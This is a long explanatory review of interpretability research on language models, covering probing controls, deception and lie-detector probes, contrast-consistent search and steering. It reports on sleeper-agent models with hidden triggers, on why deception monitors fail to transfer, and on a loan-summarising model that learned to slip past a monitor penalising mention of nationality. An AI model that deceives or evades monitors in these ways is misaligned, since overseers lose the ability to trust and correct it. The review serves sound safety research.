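In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict the properties that people associate with words from BERT's word vectors. On one dataset the models scored 0.25, close to the method's ceiling of 0.27. With the properties shuffled at random, they still scored 0.10. The paper describes the shuffled scores as nearly equal to the real ones, but these figures don't support that. Its other test is more damaging, because replacing the correct categories, such as "animal" for a dog, with random ones lowered the score only to 0.23. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the vectors encode those categories.

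### Properties the network never needed

A probe can pass a memorisation test and still detect information that the network does not use. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy tested this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) by training networks on a task for which tense was useless.

The task was to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. Ravichander and colleagues built a training set of about 70,000 pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with any decision. They trained a second copy of each network on an equally large sample of ordinary pairs, then probed both copies for tense. To rule out memorisation, they kept the words carrying tense from appearing in both the probe's training and test data.

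On one network, which reads the sentence in order, the probe scored 82.9% after ordinary training and 82.8% after past-tense training, where guessing would score about 50%. The results for singular and plural subjects and objects were similar. On a much simpler network that adds up the word vectors and ignores their order, the probe scored 82.4% and 82.2%.

Most of the information about tense came from the word vectors, which other researchers had already trained on a large body of text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, the tense score for the network that reads words in order fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. Without this comparison, a researcher would have mistakenly concluded that the network learned this information from the sentence task.

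The automatic labels used to sort sentences by tense agreed with the benchmark's own labels only about 89% of the time, so some present-tense sentences were probably included by mistake. An artificial version of the experiment avoids this problem. A network had to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted a "c" at a random later position in half of the strings. The "c" was irrelevant to this task, but a probe could still detect it well above chance. Smaller networks retained less information about it.

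Ravichander and colleagues conclude that a failed probe can be more informative than a successful one. If a simple classifier cannot detect tense in any of a network's activations, the network probably doesn't use tense in any simple form.

### Erasing a property to see whether behaviour changes

A more direct test is to remove the property and see how the network's behavior changes. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT, which predicts words from their context. They trained a linear probe for a property, deleted the directions it used from the activations, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until no linear probe could do better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

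BERT normally predicted 94.1% of the words correctly in this setup. Deleting information about broad parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) reduced that to 61.9%, while deleting random directions only reduced it to 89.7%, so BERT seems to use parts of speech. A probe was also 85.1% accurate at detecting whether a word began a phrase, compared with 59.3% for guessing, but deleting this information did not hurt word prediction, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Across the six properties in the study, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much deletion reduced word prediction accuracy, though six properties are too few for this correlation to prove much on its own.

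Whether a model uses a property also depends on the situation. In the experiment above, BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the researchers hid the word, as in BERT's original training, deleting information about where phrases end lowered accuracy slightly, from 57.7% to 56.2%, while deleting random directions lowered it only to 57.3%.

Deletion may also remove too much. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) reran part of the study in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. For grammatical dependencies, the original procedure needed 779 deletions, although the model's activations have only 768 entries. Word prediction accuracy fell to 8.7%, but deleting random directions lowered it further, to 4.7%. Random deletion did more harm than targeted deletion in two of the three cases tested, so these experiments could not show that BERT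 used the property.

They then tried a gentler method, which removes one direction per class, from the average activation of all other classes to the average of that class. Removing the 41 directions for dependencies lowered accuracy to 79.5%, while random deletion left it at 94.0%. All three properties now passed the control. The original finding held in a weaker form. BERT does use grammatical dependencies, but deleting them lowers accuracy by about 15 percentage points instead of 87. *LEACE* (2023), which introduced another precise deletion method, likewise found that erasing part-of-speech information made several newer language models much worse at predicting text, while erasing random directions had little or no effect.

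Most researchers in the field now know that a probe may succeed by memorising words, and that a model may not use a property that a probe can read. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), for instance, presents both points as background.

### Lie detectors and the word "not"

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Azaria and Mitchell used probes to classify statements as true or false. They fed a language model about 6,000 true and false statements on six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements. They trained a multilayer probe on the model's activations for five topics and tested it on the sixth, so that facts specific to one topic would not be enough to classify the statements. Accuracy was generally high.

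Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt the method on a larger model, LLaMA 30b, and got similar results, including 82.6% accuracy on scientific facts. When they negated the statements, changing "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy dropped to 40.8%, which is worse than chance. A probe that ignored "not" entirely would have scored about 17%, so this one did respond to the negation, but far too little.

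Next they trained new probes on all the original statements plus 550 negated statements about companies. The training data therefore included the positive version of every scientific fact in the test, as well as many examples of negation. The new probes scored between 52.6% and 60.1%, depending on the layer.

This replication therefore reproduced the result on the original kind of statement, but the negations contradicted the interpretation. Anyone with the data could have written those negations in an afternoon, so the evidence was obtainable from the start.

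Levinstein and Herrmann also explain why more data may not solve the problem. Training a probe requires labelled statements, so researchers choose ones whose truth is not in dispute. Among these statements, truth coincides with many other properties, such as being commonly believed, easy to verify online or typical of a textbook. A probe that detected any of these properties instead of truth would score very well. But people want a lie detector for statements where truth and these properties differ, and they often don't have labels for those.

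Even an accurate probe may not detect what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann compare it to someone with an uncle who is always wrong about share prices. This person can forecast prices well by reversing the uncle's advice, but those forecasts aren't the uncle's opinions. To count as a belief, the information a probe finds would also have to guide what the model does, so it matters here too whether the model uses that information.

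Later work fixed some of these problems. *Truth is Universal* addresses the failure on negated statements and reports a classifier that separates simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy and detects more complex lies with 95% accuracy. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) found less encouraging results when it tested Azaria and Mitchell's probe on factual statements written by a language model. The probe did poorly even when trained on such statements, and changing the threshold between "true" and "false" made no significant difference.

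### Deception probes

A model can make a false statement by mistake, so safety researchers are more interested in detecting deception. They usually report a detector's performance as an AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive response gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

Anthropic's *Probes Catch Sleeper Agents* reported AUROCs above 0.99 on "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to behave dangerously when a hidden trigger appeared. The probe's training data consisted only of generic pairs, such as the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" answered with "yes" or "no", and contained no information about the trigger or the behaviour.

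*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) tested linear probes in more realistic situations, using Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a chat model that had not been trained to deceive. One probe was trained on contrasting instructions to be honest or dishonest, and another on short role-playing scenarios. AUROCs on the test datasets ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1% of unrelated chat responses, probing detected 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses.

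*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* still calls this performance insufficient as a robust defence. If one response in 10,000 is deceptive, then in a million responses the probe would catch at least 95 of the 100 deceptive ones but also raise about 10,000 false alarms. Only about one alarm in a hundred would be real. A post by the researchers, with the same title, reports that the probe sometimes fired when the model honestly confessed to an earlier deception, as one would expect if the probe responds partly to deception as a topic.

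Probes have done much worse on new datasets. *Cross-Dataset Transfer Evaluation of Deception Probes*, a forum post, describes probes trained separately on three deception datasets for each of five models. The mean AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91 on new examples from the same dataset, but 0.468 across the 30 tests on a different dataset. Eleven of the 30 values were below 0.5, and those eleven must average about 0.41 or less to bring the mean so low, so some probes tended to rank honest responses above deceptive ones. Detectors also failed to carry over from one type of lie to another on Liars' Bench, a larger benchmark that Anthropic cites.

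### What counts as an example of deception

Probes might transfer poorly because they are flawed, or because the same label covers different things in different datasets. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) that nobody yet has the examples needed to evaluate a deception detector properly. Chughtai also worked on the 2025 deception probes.

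They are concerned with strategic deception, in which a system acts in order to make someone believe something false, as a poker player does when bluffing. They contrast this with reflexes, such as an opossum playing dead when threatened, presumably without any thought about what the predator believes. A sleeper agent might be closer to the opossum, in which case an AUROC of 0.99 on sleeper agents is little evidence that a probe can detect a schemer.

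Deliberate concealment and a learned habit are hard to tell apart from behaviour alone. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that other researchers had trained to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, and a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It might have been concealing its reasons, or it might have acquired a habit of writing harshly about some applicants. To find out, researchers would have to change the situation, especially the model's evidence about the monitor, and see whether its behaviour changes accordingly.

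Role-play is another difficulty. Chat models rarely deceive unprompted, so researchers often put them in fictional scenarios that encourage it, and a model playing a liar may have no intention of misleading anyone. A prompt can also change what the model treats as true, so a statement that contradicts its usual answer may be sincere. This affects Liars' Bench, which counts a reply as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and wrongly answered a question it otherwise gets right.

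von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, show how much this matters in practice. They collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists, and had people review them. Many of the eight earlier probes they tested failed, especially when they had to separate correct from incorrect answers given by the same character. If a probe follows the character's beliefs, it fails as a detector of falsehood, though one could argue that it is doing its job as a detector of insincerity. The label has to settle which of these the probe is for.

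Smith and colleagues consider several ways around the problem, including using the model's written reasoning to label its responses, training models to deceive, and collecting naturally occurring cases. They think all are worth trying but none is sufficient alone. Most of their objections apply equally to detectors that don't use the model's internals.

### Comparing probes with a reader of the text

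A language model computes its activations from text, so a probe may pick up clues that anyone could find by reading. If a transcript contains the sentence "I must hide this from my manager", a reader can spot the deception without looking at activations. A deception probe should therefore be compared with a baseline that uses only the text. In their post on the 2025 probes, the researchers acknowledged this problem and said they would like to see tests where the deception is not obvious from the transcript.

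*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) compared two probes, one of them the 2025 deception probe, with a classifier based on the model's output probabilities and a judge that reads the model's written reasoning. When a prompt told the models to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models, across 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters.

Cooney also trained 13 models to say the opposite of what they believed, and confirmed their beliefs from their written reasoning. On these models, both probes and the output-based classifier got sharply worse. The judge that read the reasoning stayed at 0.82 balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers. The comparison somewhat favours the judge, because Cooney selected models whose beliefs were visible in their reasoning. The judge would have much less evidence if a model didn't write its reasoning down. Still,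 the probes did worse than the judge in cases where looking inside the model should have helped.

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) builds a similar comparison into an audit. It trains lie detectors with different levels of access to four open-weight models, then tests them on types of lie that were not in the training data.

Even a perfect probe for false statements would miss deception that doesn't involve any. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested three open-source models and found that some can reliably mislead people without saying anything false.

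### Probes in deployed systems

The narrower claim that has survived is that a probe can sort activations into labelled groups, often with high accuracy, if the labels are reliable and new inputs resemble the training data. This doesn't show that the model uses the property, or that the probe has found truth or deception in general. Accurate sorting is enough for some kinds of monitoring. For example, people can label conversations about building weapons by reading them, and it makes little difference whether a probe that flags them responds to the concept itself or to a set of related words, as long as it keeps flagging the right conversations.

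Probes also take little compute. The activations of Llama-3.3-70B have 8,192 entries at each layer, so a linear probe on one layer adds 8,192 multiplications for each word or word fragment, compared with roughly 70 billion for the model itself. Using a second language model to check every conversation would take far more compute than a probe, so a probe can be worth running even if it is somewhat less accurate. For example, it can be used to choose which conversations the second model should check.

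A team at Google has used probes this way in production deployments of Gemini, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). This is good evidence that Google considers the probes worth running, but it doesn't show how often they are right. According to the summary of *Did you lie?*, existing lie detectors cannot support confident claims about when a model is lying, but they may still be useful alongside other tools.

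## Finding truth by consistency: contrast-consistent search

Most of the lie detectors in the previous section learned from labelled examples. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a probe on yes-or-no questions without labelled answers. CCS relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

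Contrast-consistent search was an attempt to recover the truth from a model's activations even when its output is false. A model trained to imitate human writing may repeat common misconceptions, and one trained on human ratings may learn to write falsehoods that the raters can't detect. If the activations still represent the truth, a probe might find it. This would be most useful for questions that people can't answer.

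### How the method works

CCS turns each question into a contrast pair by writing it once with each answer, for example "Are whales mammals? Yes" and "Are whales mammals? No". It then runs the network on both texts and keeps the activation at the end of each.

The two activations differ partly because one text is true and the other false, and partly because one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". Normalisation removes the effect of the final word by subtracting the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation, and likewise for "No". Suppose one entry of the activation is 7 for "Yes" and 1 for "No" on the whale question, and 5 for "Yes" and 3 for "No" on "Is seven an even number?" The averages are 6 and 2, so the normalised entries are 1 and −1 for the whale question, and −1 and 1 for the number question. These entries now separate the two questions by their correct answers.

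A linear probe turns each normalised activation φ̃ into a probability that the text is true:

p(x) = σ(θ·φ̃(x) + b)

θ is the probe's direction, b is a constant, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts θ and b to make the sum of two losses small. With x⁺ for the "Yes" text and x⁻ for the "No" text, they are:

consistency loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

confidence loss = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

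The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could achieve that by giving 0.5 to every text, so the confidence loss pushes the smaller probability towards zero. If the probe gives 0.9 and 0.2, the losses are 0.01 and 0.04, a total of 0.05. The total is 0.25 if it gives 0.5 to both texts, and 0.64 + 0.81 = 1.45 if it gives 0.9 to both. CCS averages the total over all pairs, trains the probe ten times from random starting points and keeps the run with the lowest loss.

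To answer a question, CCS averages p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) and answers "Yes" if the result is above 0.5. For the pair with p(x⁺) = 0.9 and p(x⁻) = 0.2, the average is 0.85, so the answer is "Yes". But training doesn't determine whether a high value means true or false, because a probe that gives 1 to every true text and 0 to every false one has the same loss as a probe that does the reverse. Burns and colleagues scored both interpretations on the test questions and reported the better score.

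An appendix explains how, in principle, to choose the sign without labels. If two statements fall into different groups, one is true and the other false, so their conjunction must be false. The group that contains the conjunction is the false one.

### What the paper reported

Burns and colleagues tested six language models on ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. The averages below exclude the model T0, whose training covered nine of the ten datasets.

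| Method | Mean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Model's own answers | 62.8 |
| Model's own answers, adjusted to half "Yes" and half "No" | 67.2 |
| Top principal component of the contrast pairs | 69.2 |
| Search for two clusters in the contrast pairs | 69.8 |
| CCS | 71.2 |
| Probe trained with labels | 83.7 |

CCS was also less sensitive to prompt wording. The standard deviation of its accuracy across prompts was 3.2 points, compared with 6.1 for the adjusted answers. A probe trained on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% on other datasets, so CCS was detecting something common to different tasks.

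One experiment tried to mislead the models by putting a list of absurd answers before each question, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. The accuracy of one model's adjusted answers (UnifiedQA) fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on that model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. A list of correct answers had a similar effect, so the absurd list may have simply confused the model, rather than made it give false answers while still encoding the true ones. The list had little effect on most of the other models.

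The paper justified calling the result "truth" by claiming that few other features of a language model are likely to satisfy the same consistency properties. The later dispute is mainly about this claim, since nobody doubts that the probes were fairly accurate on these datasets.

### The human simulator

A year earlier, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) had described something other than truth that would satisfy these conditions. Its example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the security camera will show, and another part, the reporter, answers people's questions about what is really happening. If a thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera so that it still shows one, the predictor must account for the tampering to forecast the picture correctly. The reporter should then say that the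 diamond is gone.

People can train the reporter only on cases they can judge. It may become a direct translator, which reports what the predictor has computed, or a human simulator, which gives the answer a person watching the video would believe. The two give identical answers throughout training and differ only when the video misleads people.

The consistency test in CCS cannot exclude the human simulator, because someone fooled by the camera also has consistent beliefs. They are confident that the diamond is in the vault and equally confident that it is not missing. A human simulator might give 0.98 to "Is the diamond in the vault? Yes" and 0.02 to the "No" version, for a loss of 0.0004. A direct translator would give 0.02 and 0.98, for the same loss.

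CCS avoids one cause of the problem because it trains the probe without human labels, so training doesn't reward the probe for reproducing human mistakes. But language models learn from human writing, and people's beliefs help predict what they write, so a model could easily represent those beliefs anyway.

Christiano and colleagues also considered a stronger test, comparing answers across many situations. Suppose tampering occurs in two nearly identical burglaries but is obvious in only one. A reporter that mentions tampering only in that case is probably simulating a human. Their counterexample is a reporter that works out which checks people can apply and gives answers that pass them. They suspect that such a strategy always exists, since consistency checks would otherwise be enough to determine the truth, but they call this argument far from watertight.

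Burns and colleagues cite the 2021 report but describe its problem as a theoretical worst case, while their own aim was to make progress with existing models. The distinction is fair, since the human simulator doesn't show that CCS finds human beliefs in any particular model. But it does show, without any experiment, that a low loss is no evidence that CCS hasn't found them.

### The comparison with principal component analysis

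Two of the methods in the accuracy table use contrast pairs without the CCS losses. Both take the difference between the two normalised activations in each pair. One uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction along which these differences vary most. The other looks for a direction along which they form two clusters. Their accuracies are 97% and 98% of CCS's. An appendix to the paper gives them slightly higher scores, 70.1% and 70.2%, which narrows the gap further.

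The original paper therefore already showed that the new losses added little, although researchers often attributed CCS's success to the consistency condition. In May 2023 a critic used the paper's own figures to argue that the contrast pairs accounted for almost all of the performance. Even the remaining gap might not come from the losses, because CCS learns the constant b and the other two methods have no equivalent.

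PCA does use consistency indirectly. Let s⁺ and s⁻ be the scores that a direction gives to the "Yes" and "No" texts. Normalisation makes both average zero, so the variance of their difference is:

Var(s⁺ − s⁻) = E[(s⁺)²] + E[(s⁻)²] − 2E[s⁺s⁻]

The first two terms are large when scores are far from zero, which resembles confidence. The last term raises the total when the two scores have opposite signs, which resembles consistency. The similar results therefore don't show that consistency is irrelevant, but they do suggest that both methods pick out whatever most strongly separates the two texts in a pair. Burns and colleagues took the success of PCA as a sign that truth is a prominent feature. It may well be in datasets of clear-cut questions where little else distinguishes the two texts.

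### Random probes and the choice of sign

The original paper did not test untrained probes. A researcher who reran the method in March 2023 tested them on UnifiedQA and GPT-J, using datasets where a probe trained with labels reached at least 90% accuracy. Probes with random directions averaged 75% accuracy on some of the easier datasets.

This is possible because the experimenter chooses the sign after seeing the test results. If a probe gets 40% of the answers right, reversing every answer gives 60%. If the answers to 400 questions were independent coin tosses, choosing the better sign would raise the average accuracy only from 50% to about 52%. It can raise it more for random probes, because a probe's answers to different questions are correlated. If the activations form two well-separated groups, a random direction may mostly separate them, and it is equally likely to label them the right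 or the wrong way round. For example, five probes with accuracies of 25%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 75% average 50%, but choosing the better sign for each raises the average to 64%.

The paper stated how it chose the sign, so readers could have worked out that 50% was too low a baseline. Finding the correct baseline required an experiment, but a very easy one, since every CCS run begins with a random probe.

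Burns replied that future work should include this comparison. He noted that raising accuracy from 75% to 95%, as CCS did in the settings where random probes were strongest, cuts errors by a factor of five. He saw the success of random probes as further evidence that accurate directions are easy to find, but doubted that random probes would do as well on most models and datasets.

The same experiments tested whether CCS had found a unique direction. After training one probe, the researcher trained another at right angles to it, then a third at right angles to both, and so on up to 20. Average accuracy declined only slightly. On UnifiedQA, for example, it fell from 92% for the first probe to 91% for the second. This seemed to contradict the idea that a model has only a few truth-like features.

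Burns answered that the 20 probes might all divide the questions the same way. Suppose every true text has the activation (1, 1, 1) and every false one (−1, −1, −1). Three probes that each read a different entry are at right angles to one another but give identical answers. Showing that a model has several truth-like features would require accurate, consistent probes that disagree about particular questions, and these experiments did not test for such disagreements. The result does show that the direction CCS returns is only one of many that work.

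The trained probes were often inconsistent on new questions, a less-noticed finding that is harder to reconcile with the method's rationale. Their loss was sometimes above 0.2, which a probe would get by giving 0.4 to every text. They often gave high probabilities to both "Yes" and "No", or low probabilities to both, but still gave the correct answer the higher probability. Burns said that he cared more about accuracy than loss, and regarded CCS mainly as a way to sort examples into clusters. But if the probes can be accurate without being consistent, their accuracy is not evidence that consistency identifies truth.

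### Every yes-or-no feature fits the loss

In December 2023 a team at Google DeepMind showed that the CCS loss does not favour truth over any other way of dividing the questions. The first theorem of Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, is easy to prove on four questions. Take a probe that ignores truth and responds only to whether the question mentions an animal:

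| Question | Correct answer | Mentions an animal? | p for "Yes" text | p for "No" text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are whales mammals? | Yes | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| Do spiders have six legs? | No | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| Is Oslo in Norway? | Yes | No | 0 | 1 |
| Is seven an even number? | No | No | 0 | 1 |

For the two animal questions, the consistency loss is [1 − (1 − 0)]² = 0. For the other two, it is [0 − (1 − 1)]² = 0. The smaller probability in every pair is 0, so the confidence loss is also 0. Both losses are squares and cannot be negative, so no probe can have a lower loss. Yet this probe gets only two of the four questions right, and reversing its answers also gets two right.

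The proof takes any feature h that is 0 or 1 for each question and sets p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h, which makes both losses zero. With four yes-or-no questions, for example, all 2⁴ = 16 possible sets of answers achieve zero loss. This follows from the two formulas in the original paper, so readers could have seen the problem from the start, although no one published the theorem for a year.

A second theorem covers imperfect probes. If a probe gives 0.9 and 0.2 on some question, another probe can give 0.1 and 0.8 on that question and match the first everywhere else. The two probes have the same total loss if the confidence loss is slightly corrected to treat high and low probabilities alike. One can therefore flip the answers to any set of questions without changing the loss.

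Farquhar and colleagues point out that these theorems do not show that training will find such probes, or that a linear probe can express them. In the animal example, both texts in a pair mention the same animal, so a direction for "animal" gives them the same score. The probe needs a direction that is high for animal questions ending in "Yes" and non-animal questions ending in "No", and low for the other two combinations. A linear probe can't get this by combining separate directions for "animal" and "Yes". The network must already represent the combination, and only an experiment can show whether it does so for irrelevant features.

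### Planting a distraction

Farquhar and colleagues therefore added an irrelevant word to the end of each film-review prompt, using "Banana" for a random half and "Shed" for the rest. They tested CCS, PCA and k-means (a standard clustering technique) on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, using 50 random starting points.

All three methods usually distinguished favourable reviews from hostile ones well, but adding the extra words reduced their accuracy to 50%. PCA, k-means and many of the CCS probes now separated the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts instead, and some of those probes did so with 100% accuracy. Probes trained with labels still worked well, so the activations still contained the information about the reviews, but it was no longer the most prominent difference among them.

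In a more realistic version of the banana experiment, the prompt described a character, Alice, as an expert on film reviews and added either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", again at random. The unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. With T5-FLAN-XXL, an instruction-tuned model, the result was similarly clear only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times.

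The probe had not found the correct answer, and it may not have found Alice's beliefs either. Each text contained one "positive" or "negative" from Alice and another as the proposed answer, and Farquhar and colleagues mention the simpler possibility that the probe only detected whether the two words matched.

Their third experiment removed this shortcut by never stating Alice's opinion on the question at hand. The prompt showed Alice classifying texts by topic correctly, except those about companies, which she always misclassified because she disliked capitalism. Nearly half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer on texts about companies, while performing fairly well on other topics. Changing only the random starting values could switch a probe from one behaviour to the other. PCA and k-means still gave mostly correct answers, so CCS, which was designed around consistency, did worse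 on this test than the general-purpose methods.

Researchers could have gathered this evidence in 2022, since planting a distraction required no new technology. Some of the results come from T5, one of the models in the original paper, and changing the prompts takes a few lines of code. Similar controls for probes, including Ravichander and colleagues' irrelevant letter and Hewitt and Liang's random tags, had existed since 2020 at the latest.

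Farquhar and colleagues also found that natural changes to the prompt considerably affected the results. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, Chinchilla's results improved when the prompt included an instruction to interpret each question literally. The instruction may have changed what the model represented, or only which feature was most prominent. Without labels, a user could not tell which prompt gave the better probe.

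### How many truth-like features there are

Burns had anticipated part of this criticism. In a December 2022 post, he accepted that CCS might find a truth-like feature other than the truth, such as what a human would say. He expected a model to have only a few such features, so that a little extra information would be enough to identify the right one.

Farquhar and colleagues think large models probably have many truth-like features. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict internet text, and each set of beliefs is roughly consistent. Their experiments support this only indirectly, because they planted the competing opinions themselves. Nobody has counted the truth-like features in a large model, so the disagreement is still unresolved. But anyone who wants to use the method has to show that it found the right feature, since the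 wrong one would give confident and consistent answers to the wrong question.

Work on "quirky" models was more encouraging. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2024) trained language models to make systematic mistakes whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Probes on the middle layers could usually still recover the correct answer. However, the best results came from combining contrast pairs with labels, so they are stronger evidence for the pairs than for the unsupervised loss.

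### Eliciting answers without labels since 2025

Burns was also among the researchers behind a newer method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM). Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, dropped the probe and let the model label a whole dataset. ICM searches for the set of labels with the highest score:

score = α × (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions)

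Mutual predictability measures how well the model can predict each label from all the other labelled examples, and α sets its weight in the score. The search typically begins with eight random labels and adds or revises one at a time. It usually keeps changes that raise the score and occasionally accepts one that lowers it, which helps it escape a poor start. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the resulting labels.

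The difference from CCS is large on all three main benchmarks. The reference column gives accuracy after training on correct labels for the first two benchmarks and on ordinary human labels for the third.

| Task | CCS (%) | ICM (%) | Reference (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school maths problems | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| Recognising common misconceptions | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 |

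The comparison favours CCS because its figures use the best layer and the better sign, but it also favours ICM, which retrains the model while CCS trains only a small probe. ICM also relies much less on logical consistency than CCS does. Removing the contradiction term made little difference on the misconceptions, but on the choice between replies, ICM then nearly always gave every example the same label. Wen and colleagues attribute most of ICM's success to mutual predictability.

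These benchmarks cannot rule out the human simulator, because a model that simulated well-informed people, who know the answers, would score just as well. A fourth task, guessing which of two blog posts a man had written, gives better evidence. Human judges got only 60% right, while ICM reached 79.7%, close to the 80.5% from training on correct labels, so it was not merely reproducing what a typical judge would say.

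ICM can still only find concepts that are already prominent in the model. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The model could not have learned this preference beforehand, and ICM did no better than chance.

The claims about practical use became more modest. An early summary, *Unsupervised Elicitation* by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, reported that a chat assistant built from Claude 3.5 Haiku without human labels outperformed a similar assistant trained with human labels. In the later paper, an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet matched its human-supervised counterpart on average, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and code. The later result is not a failed replication of the earlier one, because the models differ.

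The search procedure also seems to matter less than one might expect. In early 2026, *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues) compared ICM with simpler procedures. In one of these, the model labels examples, those labels go into the next prompt, and the process repeats. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that this procedure produces labels about as accurate as ICM's with much less compute.

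### The stress tests of 2026

Canavan and colleagues tested CCS, PCA, this repeated prompting and several combinations of them on data that resembled real use more closely. They compared these unsupervised methods with a baseline of random probes and with probes trained on labelled examples of an easier task. They did not test full ICM with fine-tuning, so the results apply to it only indirectly.

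The first tests used distracting features. For each maths problem, the model had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution, and the prompt sometimes stated that a character agreed with one of them. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Adding extra punctuation to a solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense by less than 2.

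Other tests used naturally occurring features. When the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their correctness. A combination of many PCA directions avoided this problem, but it did not solve a similar one on a set of news comments, where the methods tended to detect toxicity even when the prompt asked about sexual content.

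A second difficulty is that real datasets are rarely half true and half false. If every solution in the training set is correct, every "Yes" text is true and every "No" text is false, so normalisation should remove truth along with the final word. CCS and PCA did get significantly worse on maths problems in this case. But they did as well as usual or better when every solution was wrong, which the paper describes as surprising and does not explain.

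The researchers also tested the methods on detecting malicious sequences of computer commands after training on sets that were 99% or 100% safe. No unsupervised method had an AUROC above 0.75. A probe trained on labelled size comparisons reached 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model, but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one.

Finally, they mixed maths problems with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method should be confident about the maths and uncertain about the opinions, but most methods were about equally confident about both. In their March 2026 summary, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan and colleagues report that repeated prompting ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct.

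No method did well on all three kinds of test. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures could go unnoticed, because people would use these methods on questions whose answers they cannot check. Even in the stress tests, the researchers used correct answers to choose the sign of the unsupervised probes. Someone without those answers could not do that, and might read every result the wrong way round.

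## Steering: changing behaviour by adding a direction

Steering changes a model's activations while it runs, usually by adding a direction that researchers associate with some behaviour, such as flattery or refusing a request. If the output then changes as expected, the direction affects what the model does. Probes and contrast-consistent search only read activations, so their accuracy alone cannot show this. Steering also appealed to people who wanted to control models without retraining them.

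The first papers, in 2023, reported large average effects. Later tests confirmed that steering often shifts behaviour on average, but found that it can have the opposite of the intended effect on many inputs. They also found that a written instruction usually controls a model better.

### Making and applying a steering vector

Researchers make a steering vector v in the same way as the film-review direction at the start of this report. At one layer, they subtract the mean activation for texts that show the opposite of a behaviour from the mean for texts that show the behaviour. They then add a multiple of v to the activation h at that layer while the model processes new text:

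h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the model away from the behaviour.

In the film-review example, the direction was (2, 0, 2), and one hostile review had the activation (1, 4, 1). With α = 0.5, steering changes this activation to (1, 4, 1) + (1, 0, 1) = (2, 4, 2). The review's score rises from 4 to 8, past the threshold of 6, so a probe would now classify it as favourable. Whether the model also writes something favourable depends on how the later layers process the new activation.

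Three versions of the method appeared in 2023. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) introduced activation addition, which needs only one pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". It adds the difference between their activations to the model's activations at the beginning of the user's prompt. The main experiments used GPT-2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. A vector for weddings raised the share of completions containing wedding-related words from about 2% to more than 90%.

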